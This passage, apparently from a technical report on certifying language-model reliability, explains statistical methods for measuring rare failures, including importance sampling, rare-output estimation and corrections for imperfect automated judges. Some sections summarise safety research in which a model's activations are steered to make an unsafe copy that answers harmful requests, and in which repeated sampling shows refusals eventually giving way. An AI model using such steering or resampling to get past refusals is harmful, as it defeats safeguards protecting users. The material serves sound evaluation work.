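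Such filters probably remove many errors, but the remaining questions are likely to be easier than the stratum they are supposed to represent. Finding the answer in a passage is also weak evidence that the answer is correct, since a passage that contains "Dublin" may have nothing to do with the question. For a high-stakes stratum, an expert needs to look up each thinly documented fact. If that is too expensive, the certificate should state that it covers only facts with a published source.

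Other rare knowledge has never been in a database. A hospital's procedure for transferring patients may exist only in an internal document, and nobody may have written down how an experienced nurse handles an exception to it. A language model can turn the document into triples for a person to check, as when building a graph for LLMCert-C, but it cannot do this with knowledge that nobody has recorded.

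Machine translation can extend a test to languages with little written text, although the available evidence comes from easier cases. Draetta and colleagues translated their reference sentences between English, Italian and Spanish and used another model to correct mistakes. Native speakers then rated the accuracy of 300 translations that a quality-scoring program had marked as weaker. Their average ratings were between 4.45 and 4.72 out of 5, depending on the language pair. These are three of the best-documented languages, so the result is weak evidence about a language with a few thousand web pages. The tested models also tended to score higher against machine-translated references than against human-written ones, so generated references can make a model look better than it is.

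### Generated questions and real use

A question about a rare entity may be valid even if nobody would ask it. Sun and colleagues recalculated their results using only relations people are more likely to ask about. GPT-4's accuracy on books rose 17.8 points, from 21.3% to 39.1%, while the gap between its scores on head and tail books was only six points. On films, its accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 43.8%. In some fields, the choice of relations can therefore affect accuracy more than the rarity of the entities does.

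Adaptive search is a form of debug testing, so its questions are even further from ordinary use. It can also make a topic look unusually weak when it is not. Suppose a model fails 10% of questions on each of 100 topics, and a generator tries 20 questions per topic. There is about a 68% chance that the model will fail at least six of the 20 on at least one topic, an apparent failure rate of 30% or more. If the generator then reports its results for the worst topic, the apparent weakness will be due to chance.

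To avoid this, an assessor can use the search only to choose topics and then estimate the failure rate from new questions drawn at random within each topic. Estimating a rate for the whole system would also require the operational profile, which a generator cannot supply.

### What programs can generate now

Automatic generation is reliable enough for questions about single, stable facts with short answers, such as film credits and the locations of institutions, if a well-maintained database records them. People still have to approve the templates and check a few hundred items, but this takes far less time than writing thousands of questions. The templates should identify each entity unambiguously, for example by including the publication year for *Choke*.

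For questions that require a reasoning step, CoLoTa-style substitution is the most promising method, although a person should read every item. Generators such as SafeAudit are already useful for finding unusual ways an agent can fail, but not for estimating how often it fails.

Programs cannot yet generate dependable tests of unwritten local practice, languages with very little text, or advice that requires expert judgement. In these areas, a language model can draft the question, but an expert must supply or confirm the answer.

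The hospital assistant falls in between. A medical graph could provide thousands of questions about which drugs treat which rare diseases, but doctors seldom phrase their questions that way. It would be better to take real questions about common diseases from the hospital's query log and have a program substitute similar rare diseases. Specialists would then reject the questions that no longer make sense and write the reference answers from the treatment guidelines. This would give the assessor realistic wording and enough cases for a 4% limit, though the specialists would still do the most expensive part of the work. The test should also keep real questions about rare diseases, because doctors may ask about an unfamiliar disease quite differently from one they treat every week.

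## Can very rare failures be measured without millions of tests?

A few hundred random questions are enough to put an upper limit of a few per cent on the failure rate in a rare stratum. Measuring very low failure rates on common requests takes many more tests. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, an assessor needs about 10 million random tests, more than 30 times the number of failure-free tests needed to rule that rate out. Several research groups have tried to reduce the number by testing mostly where they expect failures and then correcting for the bias.

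### Importance sampling

Suppose the hospital assistant also calculates drug doses, and 1% of the questions give the patient's weight in pounds. The assistant gets 10% of those wrong and makes no other mistakes, so its failure rate is 0.1%. Estimating that rate by random sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes 99,900 questions, of which the assistant will answer only about 100 incorrectly.

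With importance sampling, the assessor can devote half the test to questions in pounds and give each result a weight that undoes the bias:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the answer to question xᵢ is a failure and 0 if it isn't, P is the probability of the question in use, and Q is its probability in the test.

| Questions | Share in use | Share in the test | Weight | Failure rate |
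|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10% |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |

In a test of 1,900 questions, about 950 are in pounds and about 95 of those fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.02, so the estimate is 95 × 0.02/1,900, or the correct 0.1%. The variance of one weighted result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02² − 0.001² = 0.000019, which is 19 times the square of the failure rate. Dividing 19 by 0.1² gives 1,900, the number of questions needed for a relative standard error of 10%. With random sampling, the multiple is 999 instead of 19, so the same precision takes 99,900 questions.

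If a specialist needs 15 minutes to grade each answer, the saving is about 24,500 hours. But the assessor has to know which questions are risky and how common they are in use.

### When the sample misses a failure

Suppose the assistant also has a weakness that the assessor doesn't know about: it fails whenever a question gives the weight in stone, a British unit, as one question in 1,000 does. The true failure rate is now 0.2%. If the half of the test outside the pounds group follows the usual proportions, there is about a 38% chance that none of the 1,900 questions gives a weight in stone. The estimate will then be about 0.1%, half the true rate. The calculated standard error will still be about 10%, so the assessor can't tell from the results that anything was missed.

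If the sample does contain one question in stone, that failure counts as 1.98 and adds slightly more to the estimate than the 95 failures in pounds combined. The method is still *unbiased*, which means its estimates would average 0.2% over many repetitions of the test, but an assessor normally runs the test only once. Because of the second weakness, bringing the relative standard error down to 10% would now take 49,900 questions, exactly as many as with random sampling.

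*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. The usual precaution is *defensive sampling*, which draws part of the test from the original distribution so that no weight can become very large. No weight in the example exceeds 1.98, so it already has something close to this protection, but it still has a 38% chance of missing the problem.

A certificate needs an upper bound on the failure rate, and the biased test can give a looser bound than a random one. Suppose the assessor finds 95 failures in 950 questions in pounds and none in the other 950. An exact calculation has to bound each group separately, with a 2.5% chance of error for each. The bounds are about 12% for questions in pounds and 0.39% for the others, which gives roughly 0.5% overall. A random test of 1,900 questions with two failures, about the number expected at a rate of 0.1%,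 gives a bound of 0.33%. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known weakness, but ruling out unknown ones still takes many trials without a failure.

### Learning where a model fails

An assessor who doesn't know a model's weak spots in advance can try to learn them from early failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school arithmetic in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of maths questions, into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks. Each template produced about 100,000 different questions, and a formula supplied the right answers. They tested three fairly small models. A model answered each question 4 to 24 times, depending on the experiment, and failed a question if its most common answer was wrong or tied with another.

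To find the risky questions, they used the *cross-entropy method*, which has five steps.

1. Draw a batch of questions, with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Keep the questions that the model got wrong, weighted to correct for any bias in how they were drawn.
3. For each blank, calculate the share of the weighted failures that each value accounts for.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
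5. Repeat the process ten times with the new probabilities, then mix in some of the original distribution and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

This works only if failures follow a pattern, and they did. In each row of the table, a single value in one of a template's blanks accounts for more than four-fifths of a model's failures on that template.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of questions | Share of failures | Typical mistake |
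|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water in a given ratio | 1 part water | 7% | 86% | Converts cups to teaspoons for no reason |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Coloured juggling balls | 2/7 | 3% | 82% | Gives 12 for 84 × 2/7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit grown in a field | 35 units of land | 11% | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

In the paper's headline result, for Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 votes per question, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow confidence interval. Judging by the paper's measure of concentration, nearly all the failures in that case involved the single multiplication 35 × 43, which occurs in one question in 540. The typical reduction was much smaller. With the largest number of votes reported for each model and a tenth of the original distribution mixed in, the median reduction across the 17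 combinations of model and template was a factor of 4.6, and the smallest was 1.0, meaning no reduction.

The measurements could distinguish between models that would look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On a problem about fish, with 16 votes, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Most relative standard errors were around 1%.

### What the arithmetic experiment leaves open

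Some of the savings come from voting, which removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently. With four votes instead of 16, Gemini's saving on the fruit problem fell from a factor of 156 to 1.06. Kim and colleagues say the method may work less well without voting, and most products generate only one answer.

The experiment also had two advantages that assessors rarely have. A formula gave the exact answer to every question, so grading thousands of them took almost no effort. Every value of a blank was equally likely by design, so the researchers knew P exactly. For the dose calculator, an assessor would have to estimate from the query log how often each unit, age and drug comes up, and any error in those estimates would make the weights wrong too.

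The savings are also partly simulated. Fresh answers would have cost too much, so the researchers generated and stored 16 to 40 answers per question, then drew from them at random. Sixteen stored answers give only a rough idea of how a new vote among 16 would turn out. The researchers counted a saving only where 98 to 100% of the repeated intervals contained a reference failure rate, which they calculated from a billion draws. An assessor with a new model has no such reference, so they couldn't tell which settings produce trustworthy intervals.

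The method's most important limit is that it doesn't help until the model has failed at least once, and assessors would want it most for the most reliable models. If its second step finds no failures, the sampling probabilities stay as they were and the test is an ordinary random one. With eight votes, nine of the 27 combinations of model and template had no failures in about 100,000 questions, and a tenth had none in its full set of results. Kim and colleagues left these out of the comparison. The lowest nonzero failure rate the study measured was 0.017%, although the "five nines" in its title means 0.001%.

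### Rare questions and rare answers

Under the formula from earlier, failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x), a failure rate can be low in two ways. A model may always fail on a few uncommon questions, like those in stone, or it may fail on any question once in 1,000 attempts. Asking one question 10,000 times would reveal the second kind of failure but never the first. Some methods estimate how often rare inputs lead to a failure, while others estimate f(x), the chance of a bad answer to one prompt.

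In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's top choice for the next one. They used tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random token strings as inputs, such as Python code or Spanish text. The true probabilities, which they measured using about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

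One approach was importance sampling guided by gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the output. The other used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. It split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that triggers the output. The recombination method avoids that problem by assuming that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

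*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests *multilevel splitting* on the same models. This method breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones, just as one in a billion is the product of nine one-in-ten chances. The algorithm starts with many sets of activations and ranks them by how close the target token is to being the top choice. It discards the lowest-ranked sets, copies the rest with small random changes, and repeats until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

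Parulekar and Liu also propose a better way to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average for an honest estimate. Under their rule, the penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's rule keeps the penalty finite and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

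The better method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat recombination on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination won because it tends to overestimate, which a cautious assessor might well prefer. Neither method is accurate enough for a certificate, as the spread of errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Splitting may also reach some activations that no text could produce.

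### Rare answers to one prompt

A model that samples its answers at random can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

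To estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts, the researchers made an unsafe copy of the model. They added the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and safe examples to its activations as it generated text. They then weighted each harmful answer from the copy by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the copy's. If the original would write an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 and the copy with one in 10, it counts as 0.001. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about one in 10,000.

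The researchers point out that these figures provide little information about the risk in use. A harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording doesn't cover another.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the unsafe copy. Its algorithm stops the original model partway through many answers, groups similar partial answers, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. If a promising group has 1% of the total probability but only two partial answers, the algorithm might copy them until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.02%. The total weight stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups.

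In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic ending. The reference probability was 0.00124%. The best version of the method produced an average estimate within 1% of that figure, but the close match is weak evidence of accuracy. The reference came from about a million samples, only 13 of which were toxic, so its own standard error is about 28%. Estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself. The largest saving over ordinary sampling was a factor of 2.2, and a version that grouped partial answers only by their toxicity so far did worse than ordinary sampling.

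The comparison is still useful because it includes Angell and colleagues' method. On this prompt, that method's estimates varied more from run to run than those of ordinary sampling would have with the same budget. A rival group ran the test on a tiny model, but the result suggests that the savings depend heavily on the case.

Liu and colleagues' method is useful for certification because its samples can be reused when people revise the definition of failure after seeing the results, as they may do. When the researchers relaxed the threshold for a toxic story and reused the old samples, the error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, while the error of the best versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed below 4%. An unsafe copy built to produce one kind of failure seldom produces other kinds.

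### Forecasting failures in a larger deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed both kinds of rarity together. They measured the chance of a harmful answer separately for each of many prompts, then extrapolated to the worst prompt in a much larger set. The extrapolation relies on the highest probabilities growing in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of prompts grew tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000.

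The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The fit uses only the ten riskiest prompts, so chance has a large effect. It also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in use. If the test included no questions in stone, extrapolation could not reveal failures on them.

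### Which methods give a bound?

| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Reported accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Questions from a template that cause failures | Answers only, plus exact solutions and question frequencies | Relative standard errors mostly around 1% | Approximate 99% interval |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs that trigger a token | Weights, with gradients for importance sampling | Better than random sampling; zero if importance sampling finds no trigger | Estimate |
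| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs that trigger a token | Internal activations | Often several-fold errors | Estimate |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to one prompt | Internal activations and output probabilities | Matches ordinary sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples | Estimate |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful answers to one prompt | Ability to continue partial answers; activations for the best version | Up to 2.2 times more efficient on the story prompt | Estimate |
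| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest of many prompts | Output probabilities or many repeated answers | Within a factor of ten in 86% of cases at 100 times the scale | Forecast |

Only Kim and colleagues' intervals come close to what a certificate needs, but they rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly when a few unseen cases have large weights, as in the example with stone. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this weakness but doesn't apply to weighted results. Parulekar and Liu state that their method provides diagnostic evidence and cannot certify safety.

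Most of these methods also require access to the model's internals. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can usually see only the model's answers, so it cannot run them. The developer could, but the hospital would then have to trust the developer's results.

### From harmful outputs to wrong answers

There is some direct evidence that these methods work for more than harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models hallucinated or told users what they wanted to hear, and report needing only 5% of the usual number of samples. A single change to the activations can strengthen a general tendency to make things up, just as it can strengthen a willingness to answer harmful requests. It is less clear that any such change would make a particular error, such as the wrong dose of one drug, appear about as often relative to other errors as it normally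 does.

Wrong answers are also harder to recognise than toxic ones. Once enough of a story is written, a program can often detect from the text alone that it is turning toxic. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method group partial answers by the model's activations at first, then by a toxicity score computed from the text. An answer about a dose looks normal until the number appears, and checking that number requires knowing the correct dose.

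Obscure facts are a further difficulty because, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, they lack the structure that Kim and colleagues exploited. A model that gets 2/7 wrong does so in thousands of questions, so testers can use early failures to find more. A mistake about one fact doesn't help them find mistakes about unrelated facts. Failures might still cluster by type of question, as GPT-4's did on Sun and colleagues' tail questions. But GPT-4 failed most of those questions, and at such high failure rates random sampling already needs few tests.

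These methods therefore suit common tasks with rare, systematic failures and answers that a program can check. Dose calculation fits because a formula can grade the answers and a program can vary the drug, the unit and the patient's age. But when grading is automatic, the 29,956 trials without a failure needed for a limit of 0.01% take only computing time, and they provide an exact bound. It would make more sense to use the cross-entropy method first, to find and fix problems such as the one with pounds, and then run a plain random test on the corrected version.

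## Can automated judges replace expert graders?

Running 29,956 trials takes little work only if a program can also grade the answers. For some rare cases, a program can do this without a language model. For the rest, the usual substitute for an expert is an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges make mistakes, and a certificate has to account for those mistakes.

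### Oracles that need no judge

| Oracle | Rare cases it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a recorded answer | Obscure facts with short, stable answers in a database | Rejects correct answers in another form |
| Formula or executable test | Unusual inputs to calculations, code and formatting instructions | Ignores whatever the test's author left out |
| Consistency between two wordings | Any question that someone can reword without changing the answer | Misses errors that the model repeats |
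| Entailment model | Answers that should follow from a supplied document | Unreliable when the answer rewords the document heavily |

A consistency check needs no reference answer. If the hospital assistant recommends clearly different doses for the same patient when the weight is given as 70 kilograms and as 154 pounds, at least one dose is wrong, and a program can detect the mismatch. But like Dahl and colleagues' test for contradictory answers about court cases, this check can't support an upper bound on the failure rate.

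An *entailment model* is a small model that checks only whether a statement follows from a text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) used one to check the claims in an answer against its source passages. The entailment model found 92.7% of the errors, while a language model given the same passages found 91.5% and raised more false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase their sources, the entailment model did barely better than chance.

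None of these oracles works well for advice on treating a particular patient. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how rule-based programs and measures of word overlap fail on open-ended questions without reference answers, and proposes language models as graders. A judge can compare two answers or score one at a time. A certificate needs single scores because a comparison shows only which answer is better, not whether either is acceptable. Single scores may shift when the judge model changes, so the certificate should name the versions of both the judge and the tested model.

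### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests, and a judge flags 99% of the failures (its *true positive rate*, or TPR) and 1% of the acceptable answers (its *false positive rate*, or FPR). Among 100,000 answers, the judge flags 99 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable answers. Of these 1,098 flags, 91% are false. An assessor who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

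If the assessor knows both of the judge's rates, a simple formula removes the error:

failure rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here the formula gives (1.098% − 1%)/(99% − 1%), or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

The assessor has to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that experts have also graded. Small errors in the estimated FPR cause large errors in the corrected failure rate. If the assessor estimates the FPR at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.2%, double the true figure. An estimate of 1.1% gives a failure rate just below zero.

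To estimate an FPR of 1% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, experts have to grade 0.01 × 0.99/0.0005², or 39,600, acceptable answers. At 15 minutes each, that takes 9,900 hours. Without the judge, experts could estimate the 0.1% failure rate directly, with the same standard error, by grading 0.001 × 0.999/0.0005², or 3,996, random answers, which is about a tenth of the work.

The formula works much better when failures are common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and approves 30% of answers overall. About 200 expert labels then give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide can separate a weak model from a mediocre one, but it is too wide to test a 4% limit.

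The formula does help with repeated testing, because the calibration set can contain a different proportion of failures from the test set. An assessor could therefore reuse labels from an earlier version of the model, as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed. That assumption is risky, since a newer model may make subtler mistakes that the judge catches less often.

### Prediction-powered inference

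Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, in 2023. It also combines a few expert grades with many judge grades, but it doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR separately. Estimating a failure rate with PPI takes four steps.

1. The judge grades a large random sample of answers. Suppose it flags 5.4% of 30,000.
2. Experts and the judge both grade a small random sample. Suppose the experts find 12 failures in 300 answers (4%), while the judge misses one of those and wrongly flags four other answers, for a total of 15 flags (5%).
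3. The assessor subtracts the judge's rate on the small sample from the experts' rate, which gives −1 point.
4. The assessor adds this difference to the judge's rate on the large sample, and gets 4.4%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that both samples are random draws from the same distribution. With N answers in the large sample and n in the small one, its variance is

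Var(judge's verdict)/N + Var(expert's verdict − judge's verdict)/n

The first term is tiny because judge grades are cheap and N is large. The second depends mostly on how often the judge and the experts disagree, and they disagreed on 5 of 300 answers. The standard error is 0.75 points, compared with 1.13 for the 300 expert grades alone. Without the judge, the experts would have to grade about 675 answers to get a standard error that small.

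When the judge often disagrees with the experts, plain PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge. A later version, PPI++, fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, which is close to zero for a useless judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. They also showed that for pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be.

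### At most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that even with unlimited judge grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so in that case experts still have to do at least half the grading.

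"No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers acceptably. The judge therefore makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical judges.

| True failure rate | False share of flags (TPR 99%, FPR 1%) | Largest saving in labels (TPR 99%, FPR 1%) | Largest saving in labels (TPR 90%, FPR 10%) |
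|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 90% | 39% |
| 4% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 1% | 50% | 49% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | Under 1% |

The better judge is wrong about 1% of answers in every row, so the theorem applies to it once the failure rate falls to 1%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it agrees with the experts 99% of the time but saves almost nothing. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with them 99.9% of the time at that rate.

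In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which tests chatbots, using a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts saved less than half the labels except when the strongest models of the time graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but still saved less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues add that in earlier studies PPI rarely helped more than a 50% increase in expert labels would, which is equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

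The limit loosens if the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes one error for every five model failures, the best possible saving is 90%. For a model that fails 4% of the time, that means the judge can be wrong about no more than 0.8% of the model's answers.

A judge can be that much better only if judging is easier than answering, and giving the judge more information is one way to make it easier. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak describe an assistant that was asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its passages did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

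They also tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a set of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, where 50% is chance. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

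The hospital's judge should therefore be given the treatment guideline, or at least the relevant part, since the most relevant 11% of a source was enough to find 98% of the errors found with the whole source. But adding more material can reduce accuracy. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed most of the benefit of providing the article, probably because many different summaries are acceptable. A balanced accuracy just under 80% is also still much lower than that of either judge in the table.

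### Testing a limit with an imperfect judge

PPI produces an estimate, while a certificate needs a test of whether the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built one by converting the limit on failures into a limit on flags. If the limit is 4%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%, the judge will flag 2% + 88% × 4%, or about 5.5%, of the answers of a model exactly at the limit. The test lowers this figure by a safety margin and certifies the model only if the flagged share is below the result. At 95% confidence, the margin is

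1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here α is the limit on failures, a is the limit on flags, N is the number of judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the calibration set. With 10,000 judge grades and 500 expert grades, 10 of them failures, the margin is 1.2 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than 4.3% of its answers.

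The method assumes that both sets are random samples from the same distribution, that the experts' grades are correct, and that the judge is more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable answer. Feng and colleagues also derived when their test is more likely than one using only the expert grades to pass a good model. When the model's true failure rate is 2%, the limit is 4% and the judge's TPR is 90%, the judge helps only if its FPR is below about 0.9%. The judge in the example has an FPR of 2%, so the assessor would do better to use the expert grades alone.

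In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept the rate of wrong certificates to about 5%, and it clearly beat the expert-only test when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. The paper's main illustration uses 100 expert labels and a limit of 25%, which is much looser than a certificate for a rare stratum would normally need. The guarantee relies on a normal approximation that the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate for rare failures. At a failure rate of 1%, a calibration set of 300 answers contains about three failures, too few to estimate a TPR.

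The method measures each judge's TPR and FPR, which help an assessor choose between judges. The assessor has to make that choice with labels outside the calibration set, because picking the judge that looks best on that set would make a wrong certificate more likely.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) applies constrained maximum likelihood to try to make better use of a small calibration set. The method finds the failure rate, TPR and FPR that together best explain all the grades, with the TPR and FPR restricted to ranges suggested by the expert labels. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. On toxic comments and unsafe answers, the mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with competing methods. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to 30%, about as much as adding 40% more expert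 labels would.

Dorner and colleagues' theorem covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't formally apply to this one. But the method's bias is a problem for certification. It gives an estimate with no guaranteed bound, and the theory covers fixed values of the TPR and FPR, not ranges estimated from the same labels. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, nearly all of the bias comes from error in the FPR. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in the FPR matters 99 times as much as an equal error in the TPR.

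### Bounds on the judge's own error

A hospital that trains a judge on its own guidelines needs to know how reliable that judge is. Testing a judge on its training data normally makes it look too good, so some labels have to be set aside for testing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) avoids setting labels aside by using *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which add a penalty for the complexity of what the judge has learned. The penalty works rather like a Bonferroni correction for all the judges that training could have produced, but it reserves more of the permitted error for simple ones.

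To keep the penalty small, the researchers made tiny changes to existing safety judges. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the whole change fits in 80 bits. A standard fine-tuning method took at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset and gave a useless bound of 100%.

On that dataset, BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 labelled answers, the best bounds for the five judges ranged from 16.9% to 22.6% at 95% confidence. The smallest dataset had 792 labels. By the paper's formula, a judge with an 80-bit change and no errors on 792 answers would get a bound of about 8%. If the judge had not been trained on those answers, the bound would be 0.4%. Separate test labels therefore give a much tighter bound, but the method helps when there are too few labels to set some aside for testing.

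These bounds also combine missed failures and false flags into a single error rate, but the Rogan–Gladen formula requires a separate rate for each. If we know only that a judge is wrong on less than 17% of answers, its errors could shift the measured failure rate by almost 17 points. Lamb and colleagues also assume that the graded model, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same after the test.

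### Judges on rare subjects

Every correction above goes wrong if the judge's error rates were measured on common questions and the certificate covers rare ones. Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures on common diseases but only half of those on rare ones, with an FPR of 1% on both. If the assistant fails on 6% of the rare-disease questions, the judge will flag 3.9% of the answers. With the TPR from common diseases, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.1%, so the assistant passes a 4% limit that it should fail.

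There is little direct evidence on how much worse judges are on rare subjects. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a post on the blog tianpan.co, reports that judges agree with people only 64 to 68% of the time in fields such as dietetics, mental health and legal reasoning, much less often than experts agree with each other. The post is a second-hand summary, and specialised fields are not necessarily rare ones. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge on business decisions and call for a fuller study of judges' biases. None of the studies described here measured judges separately in languages with little written text. Judges probably do worse in those languages, since language models generally do.

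Judges are also unreliable for reasons unrelated to rarity. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including sensitivity to the order and length of answers, and found overall susceptibility rates ranging from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when it graded with ordinary random sampling. Correcting for a known bias can also make a judge less accurate. In one set of summaries, the longer ones were better, and correcting for the judge's preference for length made it worse at picking the best.

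The most serious problem with using automated judges for rare facts is that the judge may get them wrong too. A judge that works out its own answer will reject correct answers when its own is wrong, and will accept any mistake it shares with the model. Dorner and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for yes-or-no questions. If several models correctly answer every question the judge answers correctly, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order, because it marks each additional correct answer wrong. In a more realistic test, the judge was Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the MMLU questions correctly, and it ranked the ten best models badly out of order.

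Adding more judges is not a dependable remedy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that many weak judges can be very accurate when combined, and that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the assessor can reverse its verdicts. But the proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the right answer. That is unlikely here, as it is for any panel of models with similar training data. Where a guideline or source document exists, including it in the prompt is a better remedy.

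### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

As a common compromise, experts check every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the others. In the earlier example with 100,000 answers, the experts grade the 1,098 flagged answers and confirm 99 failures. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error, the assessor can conclude that failures of the kind the judge catches make up at most 0.12% of all answers.

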